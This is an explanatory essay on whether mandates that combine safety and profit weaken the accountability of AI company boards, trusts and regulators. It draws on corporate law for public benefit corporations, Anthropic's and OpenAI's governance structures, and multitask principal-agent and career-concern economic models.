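# Do dual safety-and-profit mandates weaken the accountability of those who oversee AI?

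## What overseers of AI are asked to do, and what holding them to account means

Most people who oversee the development of advanced AI serve more than one goal. Directors of the leading companies have to look after both investors' money and the public's safety, and governments tend to ask the agencies that test or regulate AI to help the industry grow as well. Lawyers, economists and the companies themselves disagree about whether anyone can hold such overseers to account.

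Suppose engineers tell the board of an AI company that its newest model has failed a safety test, and that delaying its release to fix it would cost billions of dollars. That sum is realistic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Losing an eighth of those sales to a delay would cost it $2.1 billion. If the board has to either release the model or hold it back, which decision could anyone later call a breach of duty?

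At Anthropic, probably neither. The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors have met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. Directors who release the model can point to the shareholders and to everyone who would benefit from using it, and directors who delay can point to the people it might harm. A breach would take something cruder, such as a director who never looked at the test results or who had a private interest in the outcome. (Owning the company's shares does not by itself count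 as one.)

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and also a PBC, the same release could be a breach. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company agreed that its charter must contain a rule for safety and security questions. On those questions, directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors who recorded the lost billions as their reason for release would have documented a breach, but they would be much harder to fault if they recorded that humanity needed the model sooner.

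### Three kinds of overseer

Company boards are closest to the decision because they hire and supervise the chief executive. At Anthropic and OpenAI, boards must also follow the three-way balance described above, with an exception for safety at OpenAI.

Some boards answer to a body that appoints directors. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), five trustees without a financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the trustees must use their powers to ensure that it "responsibly balances" shareholders' interests with those of the public. It again described the trust's purpose as helping to balance commercial success and public good when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee. OpenAI's counterpart is a nonprofit foundation, whose directors must act to further its mission.

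Public regulators, taken loosely to include agencies that only test and advise, have the most varied goals. According to the US standards agency NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre serves as industry's main contact in government, evaluates AI systems for risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 1*, aims to promote the uptake of AI and support innovation "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights.

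### Accountability and discretion

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body that receives the account, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Under this definition, a sanction must be possible but need not be imposed.

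Bovens does not list a standard of judgement as a separate element, and in disputes about mandates the standard is often the thing in dispute. Olsen (2015), whom *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, does include it, along with establishing the facts and being able to sanction. Together the two accounts yield four questions to ask of any overseer:

1. What is the standard?
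2. Who can see the facts?
3. Who judges?
4. What follows from failure?

These questions get uneven answers in the case of the failed safety test at Anthropic. The standard is to balance competing interests, with no stated weight for each. Directors and managers can see the test results, the trust has a right to notice of certain major corporate actions, and outsiders see what the company publishes. A court could judge whether the standard was met, but only shareholders above a minimum holding can bring the case. The trust could also judge this and remove directors it had elected. But the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

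When it announced the trust, Anthropic acknowledged that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

Openness is no substitute for accountability. Bovens separates the two because publishing something does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Gadinis expects Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 to bring out much more information, partly because investors will ask for it, and that should help people outside the company see the facts. Investors can examine the information and punish the company by selling their shares, but presumably most of them will judge by returns. Consulting the public before a decision is not accountability in this sense either, because accountability comes after the fact.

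Discretion is the range of decisions an overseer can make without breaching its mandate. A government minister may have wide discretion and still answer to a parliament that can demand reasons, reject them and call for a resignation. Overseers with little discretion may also be unaccountable. A company could forbid its directors to release any model that scores above a set level on a test of bioweapons knowledge, but if nobody else ever saw the scores, nobody could hold the directors to that rule.

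Accountability weakens when directors have so much discretion that no decision would count as a failure. A forum can still summon them and hear their reasons, but it has no standard to judge those reasons by. Directors can still be held to some account for how they reached the decision. A Delaware court, for example, can ask whether a director of a public benefit corporation was informed and disinterested. Much of the disagreement about dual mandates is over whether accountability for procedure is enough when the decision concerns a dangerous model.

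In these relationships, economists call the party who does a task the agent and the party for whom it is done the principal. The agent may have interests other than the principal's. Company directors are agents of the shareholders and principals of the chief executive. A forum is often the principal, as parliament is for a minister, but it need not be, since courts judge people who were never their agents.

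The public fits badly into this scheme because it is the intended beneficiary of both companies' missions but has almost none of a principal's powers. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic's trust is an attempt to supply a substitute principal, but this raises the problem of who supervises the trustees. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. Such shareholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but they would be very unlikely to sue them for tolerating an unsafe but profitable strategy.

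### Four forms of mandate

A mandate is the set of goals an overseer must pursue, together with any rule for choosing between them. Forms of mandate differ mainly in that rule.

| Form | Rule | Example | When release after the failed test is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One goal | An ordinary Delaware company, run for its shareholders' financial benefit | Directors did not believe that release served shareholders |
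| Balancing | Two or more goals, with no rule on which prevails | A PBC | Directors were uninformed, conflicted or beyond reason |
| Ranked | A fixed order, with the lower goal pursued only as far as the higher allows | A charity's subsidiary that must put charitable purposes before profit | Directors let profit override the higher purpose |
| Threshold | One goal, subject to a fixed minimum on another | A company free to seek profit as long as no model exceeds a set level of risk | The model was over the limit |

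A single mandate restricts an overseer's reasons more than its decisions. The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only insofar as doing so advances shareholders' financial interests. They could still delay the model by arguing that a disaster would ruin the shareholders, and courts rarely second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. The restriction is tighter when someone offers to buy the company. Citing Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, Gadinis told Ortutay that even directors who thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum would have had to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

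OpenAI has used several of these forms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes a ranked mandate from the partnership agreement of an earlier OpenAI subsidiary, which had to "give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". Exempt purposes are the charitable ones that earned the parent its tax exemption. For safety questions, OpenAI now has a single mandate set inside a balancing one. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy on when a model is safe to release, relies partly on thresholds. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, the framework commits the company to stop further development once a model reaches "critical" capability in certain fields, including cyberattack. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release that the thresholds would allow, so the thresholds are a minimum beyond which the committee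 has discretion.

Ranked and threshold mandates differ only once the minimum has been met. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, at a cost of a billion dollars. Directors who must put safety strictly above profit would have to do the testing, but directors who only have to keep the risk below one in a hundred thousand would not. A threshold also has to be a definite level. The AI Act's "high level of protection" is worded like a threshold, but until someone specifies how high, an official applying it is balancing protection against other aims.

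### The three views and where they part

Critics of dual mandates argue that an overseer with two goals can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever goal it served, and so is accountable to nobody. Milton Friedman's argument that companies should pursue only profit is the best-known case for a single goal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that many legal scholars doubt PBC statutes can hold directors to account if they "sell out the stakeholders". Fried's paper on "Ben & Jerry's risk", which Fortune (2026) covered, warns that guardians of a mission may harm investors and also defeat the mission. These critics disagree on which single goal to choose. Friedman wanted profit, whereas *Not For Private Gain* describes the exclusion of profit from OpenAI's safety decisions as the most important concession the company made to the state attorneys general.

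Defenders of balancing reply that overseers cannot avoid it and that a single goal does more harm. Anthropic argues that AI may create very large externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who took no part in a transaction, and that ordinary company law gives the people affected no say. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) therefore presents the company's structure as a way to commit it to safety while earning profits for investors. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make a more general case against pursuing profit alone. They argue that regulation cannot catch every harm and that some harms, such as pollution from burning coal, are cheaper to prevent than to clean up.

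Others care less about the number of goals than about whether those goals are ranked and measured, and whether someone has the power to enforce them. This is more a way of drafting than a school of thought, and California's attorney general followed it in the agreement with OpenAI. The agreement excludes profit from one class of decisions, requires yearly public reports on the mission and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. Anthropic partly shares this view, since it thought a mandate to balance goals was inadequate without a trust to oversee it.

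Accountability depends largely on whether anyone can measure the goals. Ortutay notes that public benefit will probably be far harder to measure than profit, and the Cornell professor Sarah Kreps doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would even ask the right questions about it. Delaware requires the boards of public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on their progress against stated standards, but the boards choose those standards.

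The three camps also disagree about whether a court or anyone else can enforce a balance between safety and profit. In the first Delaware decision on public benefit corporations (PBCs), the judge applied the safe harbour (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). The ruling supports the critics, but less than it might seem to, because courts give directors of ordinary companies similar deference.

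Kreps considers the real test to be what overseers did when the goals conflicted. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume because, as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. However, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

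Finally, they disagree about whether giving each goal to a separate body improves results. Anthropic says that commercial success pays for its safety research and that the two seldom conflict day to day, which is a reason to leave both with one board. OpenAI has partly separated them by placing its safety committee in the foundation. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The AI companies' record is too short to settle this. Central banks, some with one goal and some with two, have much longer records, as do agencies that once promoted the industries they regulated.

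## How several goals weaken incentives: the economic models

Economics has a formal counterpart to the critics' complaint that an overseer with two goals answers to nobody. Economists have modelled how people divide their effort among several tasks when whoever judges them can see some results better than others. In some of these models, people respond to pay, as a company director with a large shareholding might. In others, they work for their reputation, which is closer to a regulator's situation on a fixed salary.

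### Rewarding profit when nobody can measure safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of pay for more than one task. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. Ederer, Holden and Meyer class this diversion of effort from valuable work to measured work as a form of gaming.

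The same set-up fits a director of an AI company who can work on profit or on safety. The accounts show the director's effort on profit plus some luck, and nothing shows the effort on safety. Pay consists of a fixed salary plus a reward, a, for each unit of measured profit. The director dislikes risk, so the principal has to pay extra before the director will accept a salary that depends on luck. The principal looks for the reward that produces the largest surplus, meaning the value of the work minus what the effort and the risk cost the director. That reward is:

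a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × s₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on profit and on safety.
- C₁₁ is how fast an extra unit of profit effort becomes more burdensome as the director does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for safety.
- C₁₂ is how much more burdensome work on one task becomes when the director does more of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for attention (substitutes) and negative if they help each other along (complements).
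- r is the director's aversion to risk, and s₁² is the variance of the luck in measured profit.

The director isn't paid for safety effort, so makes it only until more would be a burden. Rewarding profit keeps the director busier, so that point comes sooner. Each extra unit of profit effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of safety effort. The formula's numerator is therefore the value of a unit of profit effort minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The denominator shrinks the reward when profits depend heavily on luck or the director is very averse to risk.

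In an invented example, the director does one unit of each kind of work without any bonus, and u₁ and u₂ are the efforts on profit and safety above that baseline. The director's cost for this extra effort is (u₁² + u₂²)/2 + 0.5u₁u₂, so C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5. A unit of profit effort is worth 1, a unit of safety effort is worth 2, and r times s₁² is 1. The best reward is then (1 − 2 × 0.5)/1.75, which is zero because each unit of profit effort pushes out half a unit of safety effort worth the same amount.

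Suppose the principal nevertheless pays a reward of 1, the full value of profit effort. The director adjusts both efforts until u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 1 and u₂ + 0.5u₁ = 0, which gives u₁ = 1.33 and u₂ = −0.67. Profit effort rises from 1 to 2.33, and safety effort falls from 1 to 0.33.

| | No rewards | Reward of 1 for profit | Best rewards if safety were as measurable as profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for profit | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
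| Reward for safety | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Profit effort | 1 | 2.33 | 0.73 |
| Safety effort | 1 | 0.33 | 2.07 |
| Value of the work | 3 | 3 | 4.87 |
| Cost of effort and risk | 0 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Surplus | 3 | 1.83 | 3.93 |

Rewarding profit leaves the value of the work at 3, because the gain in profit offsets the loss of safety. But the director works harder and bears more risk, so the surplus falls to 1.83, even though the accounts show an improvement.

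The last column assumes a measure of safety effort that is as good, and as noisy, as the accounts. The principal can then reward safety heavily and even pay a little for profit. All three columns have two goals, so they differ only in measurement and reward. This is a good argument for the view that whether a mandate's goals can be measured matters more than how many it has.

The best reward for profit depends on how much safety effort is worth, so it is not always zero. It would be 0.29 if a unit of safety effort were worth 1, and −0.29 if it were worth 3. In the second case, the principal would do better to penalise measured profit.

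Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that it can be best to pay no bonus at all when the unmeasured task is essential. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time but has more trouble judging how much care the builder took. Suppose an hour of care and an hour of speed are equally hard for the builder, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time would then lead the builder to put no effort into care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. A company that could lose everything in one catastrophe is in roughly the same position as the homeowner.

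These results count against a mandate for profit alone, at least when directors' pay also follows profit. Critics of stakeholder governance who want boards to pursue only profit therefore need someone else, such as a regulator, to look after safety. But in the model, pay that depends on the share price also shifts directors' effort toward profit when their mandate includes safety.

The article's supporting evidence comes mostly from sales and retail. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation, a franchisee also owns the outlet's long-term value and so will not neglect it. That fits the theory, but a neglected restaurant declines slowly and visibly, unlike the rare disasters that worry AI overseers.

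### Goals without weights

Public bodies also have trouble measuring and weighting their goals. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, points out that having many goals does not in itself prevent strong incentives. If a government could measure every goal and give each an explicit weight, it could reward officials for the weighted total as easily as shareholders reward managers for profit.

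Governments can seldom specify in advance how an agency should balance its goals, or judge its performance against that of a similar agency. Tirole summarises the US Environmental Protection Agency's instructions as curbing pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Even if someone could measure both the pollution and the cost, what counts as reasonable would depend on the available technology, unemployment and atmospheric conditions, and nobody could list every such contingency. Comparison is also difficult because a country has only one tax authority, for example, whereas shareholders can compare General Motors with Ford. For an AI testing agency, the nearest comparison would be its counterparts abroad.

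Tirole concludes that governments should tie officials' pay only weakly to results, as they mostly do. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to give its trustees no financial stake.

Weak rewards leave officials open to other influences. These officials know more than the politicians they report to, and the companies they regulate would like them to use that knowledge selectively. One remedy in Tirole's account is to give officials less discretion, since someone who must follow a rulebook has less to offer a lobbyist. An AI regulator that had to block every model above a fixed level of risk would be harder to sway than one that weighed risk against innovation, but it would also be unable to act on much of what it knew.

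### Working for a reputation

Officials on fixed salaries still work, partly because they want promotion, re-election or a later job in the private sector. Holmstrom (1999) modelled this for a single task. In the model, an official's performance is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the total. They know roughly how much effort to expect, so they subtract it and treat the remainder as a mixture of talent and luck. If talent and luck have equal variances, outsiders credit half of any surprise to talent. An extra unit of hidden effort therefore raises their estimate of the official's talent by half a unit, which is the official's reward for the effort. Outsiders aren't misled, because they expect the effort, but an official who did less than they expected would look less talented.

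Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied this approach to government agencies and found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. Adding a task to Holmstrom's model shows one way this can happen. Suppose the same talent matters for both tasks, luck affects each separately, and all the variances are equal. Outsiders can now average two results, which cancels out some of the luck, so they credit two thirds of any surprise in the average to talent. But a unit of effort on one task moves the average by only half a unit, so the reward for that effort is half of two thirds, or one third. With n tasks, the reward is 1/(n + 1).

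Outsiders learn more about the official's talent from two results than from one, so they give each result less weight. An hour's work on either then improves the official's reputation less, which weakens the incentive to work. Tirole (2022), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, sums up the finding as "grasp all, lose all".

How much is lost depends on whether the tasks compete for the same hours. If the burden of an extra unit of effort equals the official's existing effort across both tasks, total effort drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when the second task is added. If the burden instead depends only on the effort already spent on that task, effort on each one still falls to 1/3, but the total rises to 2/3. The dilution disappears if safety and commerce require unrelated talents and future employers will pay for both, because outsiders then learn nothing about one talent from results that depend on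 the other. An AI regulator with separate teams of chemical weapons specialists and trade promoters might therefore avoid the dilution, but its chief executive, whom outsiders judge on everything, would not.

### Fuzzy missions

An overseer with two goals may quietly concentrate on one of them. Dewatripont and colleagues call an agency's mission "fuzzy" when outsiders are unsure which goals it is pursuing, and find that this uncertainty damages incentives more than the number of missions alone does.

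In a simple example with invented figures, a regulator is equally likely to be able or mediocre. An able regulator succeeds 80% of the time on the goal it concentrates on, and a mediocre one succeeds 40% of the time. Both types succeed 20% of the time on the neglected goal, by luck. If outsiders know that the regulator concentrated on safety, a success there raises their estimate of the chance that it is able from 50% to 67%, and a failure lowers it to 25%.

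Now suppose outsiders think the regulator was equally likely to have concentrated on safety or on growth. A regulator who worked on safety, succeeded at it and failed at growth gets an estimate of only 61%, because the success might have been luck. One who worked on safety, failed at it and succeeded at growth by luck also gets 61%, up from 25%. On average, success at safety now raises the estimate for a regulator who worked on safety by 30 percentage points, down from 42. Tirole described the same effect in 1993, writing that outsiders give only partial credit for good performance and partial blame for bad.

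Critics of dual mandates worry about the regulator who fails at safety but gets lucky on growth. Tirole (2022) writes that managers with one narrow mission cannot "take refuge in a correct or invented pursuit" of some part of a broader one. Under a broader mission, in Bovens's terms, the forum can still demand an explanation but can no longer tell an honest one from an excuse.

Officials can also pursue both goals at once, although in some of these models the balance is fragile. In one example that Tirole developed with Dewatripont, talent multiplies the effect of effort, and an official divides effort evenly only because both tasks help the official's reputation equally. If the official has even a slight personal preference for one task, all the effort goes into it. Outsiders then have no reason to keep judging both tasks equally, and the balance collapses. The balance can last if outsiders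 treat success at both tasks as the main sign of ability. For AI, investors, governments and future employers would have to give a company's leaders little credit for commercial success unless the safety record was also good.

Which goal officials favor may depend on whom they want to impress. Tirole notes that at the US Federal Trade Commission, lawyers stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because lawyers hope to join law firms and economists care what other economists think. Staff at an AI agency who hope to work for AI companies would concentrate on what those companies value. That might be technical skill, which would do no harm, but it might also be leniency towards them.

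Dewatripont and colleagues predict that agencies with several missions will get less autonomy. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that it makes sense to restrict what employees may do when their performance is hard to measure, and that much bureaucratic rigidity may be a sensible response to this problem.

Public benefit corporations do not fit the prediction. Their directors have several goals, and Delaware's safe harbour gives them great freedom to choose among those goals. One explanation is that founders and early investors chose this form for themselves, with no outside principal to insist on limits. California's attorney general later insisted on a limit at OpenAI.

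### Dividing the goals between people

If two goals interfere with each other, one solution is to assign them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two identical agents should assign each task to just one of them and divide the tasks by how easy they are to measure. The agent with the easily measured tasks gets strong incentives, while the other gets weaker incentives and less strenuous work. At an AI company, this would mean paying sales executives by results and assigning safety to people who earn flat salaries and have no responsibility for revenue.

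They add the caveat that a principal cannot always separate output from quality, because the worker who produces the goods also decides how carefully to make them. Similarly, engineers who train a model make safety choices throughout their work, even when safety is formally another team's job.

Dividing the goals among agencies also means that someone must settle the conflicts between them. In a 2022 paper, Tirole describes earlier work with Dewatripont that favours giving each goal to an agency that argues for it, with a referee above them, as when a prime minister decides between the economy ministry and a spending ministry. The referee still has to balance the goals, but does so with more information, because each agency has a reason to find evidence for its own case. Outsiders can also judge each agency by a simple standard.

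Several economists have found conditions under which combining tasks works better. The most direct challenge is *Policy Unbundling and Special Interest Politics* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015), which compares one official responsible for two policies with two officials responsible for one each. Suppose working on a policy takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time, a policy no one works on always fails, and keeping office is worth five units of effort. If two officials split the job and its benefits, each has a prize worth 2.5 units. A 30% chance of that is worth 0.75, less than the effort required, so neither works. A single official who can keep office by succeeding at either policy has a 51% chance if they work on both. That chance is worth 2.55 units and takes two units of effort, a net gain of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for working on one policy and zero for doing nothing.

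The combined job works because success in one area protects the official from the consequences of failure in the other. Relying on this is uncomfortable for AI safety, since a director could keep the job after a safety failure because sales were good. The advantage also tends to disappear when one task is much harder than the other, which may well be the case with profit and safety.

In Carrigan's (2018) model, from *Clarity or collaboration*, competing missions confuse an agency about its priorities, but one organisation may still do better than two if the tasks behind the goals need coordination. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities and helping its developer fix them plausibly need a good deal of coordination. Corts (2007) also departs from the usual advice, showing in *Teams versus individual accountability* that it can be best to share a poorly measured task among several agents.

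Evidence from real agencies suggests that it matters which goals are combined. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, which covers a broad set of US federal agencies, found that those with more programmes performed worse. Much of the trouble came from programmes that required staff to support and restrain the same target, which left them unsure of the agency's priorities. An agency that both inspects and promotes AI companies has this conflict, but one that inspects them and runs a weather service does not. This is a correlation, though, and governments may give conflicting jobs to agencies that already face harder problems. Regulators that lost their promotional duties offer a closer test.

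### How well the assumptions fit AI

Much depends on whether safety and profit compete for effort. Anthropic's argument that commercial success pays for safety research suggests that they help each other. In the formula, though, revenue that pays for research changes the value of safety work to the principal by making that work more productive. It does not ease the burden described by C₁₂, which falls on a director with a fixed number of hours.

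A test that finds commercial bugs and dangerous behaviour in the same run would be a clearer example of tasks that help each other. If C₁₂ in the earlier example were −0.5, the best reward for profit would rise from zero to 1.14, and paying it would raise effort on both tasks. Both kinds of case surely occur in AI companies. The goals probably complement each other when a board is deciding whether to fund better testing tools, and conflict when a finished model has failed a test and a rival is about to release its own.

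The economic models apply most directly to hidden effort, such as how many hours a board spends on safety reports or how hard a regulator looks for problems. They describe open choices less well. Releasing an AI model is a single decision that everybody can see but that is hard to judge, and the part of the theory about fuzzy missions applies best to it.

Whether overseers care more about pay or reputation depends on the post. Directors with large shareholdings resemble the director in the pay model. Regulators and trustees have more reason to care about their reputations, but reputation motivates people only under the conditions listed in Tirole's 1993 paper: the people who decide promotions must be able to see the official's performance, it must reveal something about future ability, the official must care about the future, and showing ability must not be too burdensome. Safety work often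 fails the first condition because nobody sees the accidents a good overseer prevents. Trustees near the end of distinguished careers may also have few future employers to impress, although they may care about their legacy.

Concern for reputation can also lead overseers to set the wrong priorities. Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra (2014), in *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies*, model an agency head who values both the benefit to society and the public image that comes with famous cases. They cite the US Justice Department's antitrust case against IBM, which ran for more than a decade before the department concluded in 1982 that it had no merit. Some senior officials involved later admitted to motives beyond the expected benefit to society. An AI regulator with the same motives might pursue a minor fault in a well-known chatbot and neglect an obscure model that helps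 with bioweapons.

Some overseers care about safety, and the pay model allows for this. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work for its own sake, which is why a fixed salary does not reduce effort to nothing. Suppose the director in the earlier example gets personal satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of safety effort. Without a profit reward, safety effort is 2.33, compared with 1 for a director who gets no such satisfaction. A profit reward of 1 cuts it to 1.67. The reward displaces as much safety effort as before, but far more is left. Choosing people for their convictions can therefore partly make up for the lack of a measure, if those choosing them can recognise conviction.

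Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies with a strong sense of mission neglect whatever lies outside it. Diplomats take little interest in embassy security, for example, and CIA officers worry too little about counterintelligence. Overseers devoted to preventing catastrophe might likewise care too little about delaying a medical use of AI. They could also miss dangers that their mandate did not mention. Tirole generally favours narrow missions but accepts the criticism that unforeseen events can justify an agency in going beyond its powers. This criticism carries more weight for AI than for most fields, because AI systems may gain abilities that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the regulator's mandate.

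## The case against letting company boards balance interests

Company directors who must balance several interests face both problems in these economic models, because nobody has set how much each interest counts and some of the results can't be measured. Critics of stakeholder governance, the doctrine that company leaders should weigh the interests of everyone their decisions affect, conclude that a board following it is answerable to no one. Much of their evidence comes from ordinary US companies. Laws in more than thirty states let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders.

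### One objective

The economist Michael Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so anyone who acts with a purpose needs a single objective. Suppose a board gives invented scores to its two options after a failed safety test:

| | Profit | Safety | Total if both count equally | Total if profit counts double |
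|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| Delay | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |

Neither delay nor release is best for both safety and profit. Directors who weigh the two goals equally should delay, and directors who give profit twice the weight should release. If the mandate doesn't set the weights, the board can choose them after making its decision, and nobody can show that it decided wrongly.

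But either set of weights turns two goals into one score, which the directors can maximise. Jensen's objection therefore succeeds only against a mandate without weights or a ranking. Tirole made a similar argument about government agencies.

Jensen proposes a single objective, the long-run value of the firm, and in another version of the article he calls this approach "enlightened value maximization". Managers look after employees, customers and communities, much as stakeholder theory advises, but settle each conflict by choosing the option that adds most to that value. An AI company run this way would pay for safety tests because an accident could ruin it, but only until the next test cost more than it was likely to save the company.

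That stopping point could be far too early for everyone else. Suppose a $1 billion test would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would destroy a company worth $50 billion and do $1 trillion of damage to other people. On average, the test would save the company $0.5 billion and everyone else $10 billion, so a board that maximised the company's value would skip it. Jensen claims that society does best when each firm maximises its market value, but only if there are no monopolies and no externalities such as this damage. For his single objective to work in AI, a regulator or a court would have to make companies pay for the damage they might do.

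### Whom directors have reason to please

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, add an argument about incentives to Jensen's argument about logic. The two Harvard law scholars think companies seriously harm workers, customers and the environment, and they oppose stakeholder governance because they expect it to make that harm worse.

They object to the doctrine that the welfare of people other than shareholders is an end in itself, which directors should sometimes pursue at shareholders' expense. They do not object to directors who treat employees well because it is profitable. They regard that as ordinary shareholder value under another name, and Jensen's proposal comes close to it.

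Directors would first have to decide whose welfare counts. Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed the 32 state constituency statutes in force in December 2019, which let boards consider interests other than those of shareholders. Employees and customers appear in 31, society in 13 and the environment in two, while 14 let directors consider any other group or factor they choose. Directors would then have to weigh those interests, and supporters of this approach mostly leave the method to them.

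The Oxford professor Colin Mayer (2020), in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, replies that boards face trade-offs under shareholder governance too, and that making such judgements is a basic part of a board's job. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that the difficulty of these judgements matters only because it makes the outcome depend on how directors use their discretion, and so on what directors stand to gain.

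They find that directors gain by pleasing shareholders:

- **Pay.** They looked at twenty large companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives. Outside directors there received an average of 56% of their 2018 pay in shares. Only three of the twenty companies linked the chief executive's bonus to a measured result for stakeholders.
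- **Elections.** Only shareholders vote for directors. One study that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite estimates that a contested election costs the median sitting director between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in lost income.
- **Careers.** In 1990, Pennsylvania gave its companies new defences against takeovers and let boards opt out of them. Directors who opted out, which shareholders tended to like, were three times as likely as those who kept every defence to gain a seat on another board within three years.

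One of the three companies with stakeholder measures, the electricity company Duke Energy, did give employee safety a weight of 19% in its chief executive's annual bonus, though it gave the environment only 0.5%. Presumably injuries at work happen often enough for a pay committee to count them. Minor failures of AI models may also happen often enough to count, but catastrophes do not.

Anthropic and OpenAI have changed who chooses directors, Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI through its nonprofit foundation. Bebchuk and Tallarita considered a similar reform for ordinary companies, in which customers, suppliers and communities would elect their own directors. They doubted that such scattered groups could organise a vote, or that anything would keep the elected directors loyal to them. A trust avoids the first problem by choosing directors on the public's behalf. It does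 less to keep those directors loyal, because the public has no signal like a falling share price to warn it that a director is failing. Directors' own shares and hopes of future board seats would also still give them reason to favour investors.

### What companies did after promising to serve everyone

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable dropped its position that directors' paramount duty was to shareholders. In a statement, 181 chief executives declared a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". Many newspapers treated the statement as a turning point for American capitalism.

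To test whether the companies meant to change anything, Bebchuk and Tallarita asked 173 of them who had approved the decision to sign. They reasoned that a board would normally vote on a major change of direction. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not. Most companies never replied, but the missing replies matter less than they might because a company whose board had voted had, if anything, a good reason to answer.

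The Business Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, told the *Financial Times* that most of the signatories believed they already ran their companies this way and so did not need board approval. Bebchuk and Tallarita accept this explanation and point out that it supports their conclusion.

They also read the companies' governance guidelines, the documents in which boards set out their principles. Ten of the twenty companies with a chief executive on the Roundtable's board revised their guidelines in the following year. Nine of the ten left their description of the company's purpose alone. The exception, S&P Global, added that considering other stakeholders advances shareholders' interests, which still makes shareholders the goal. (Two of the twenty, Cummins and International Paper, already had broader wording that followed their states' constituency statutes.)

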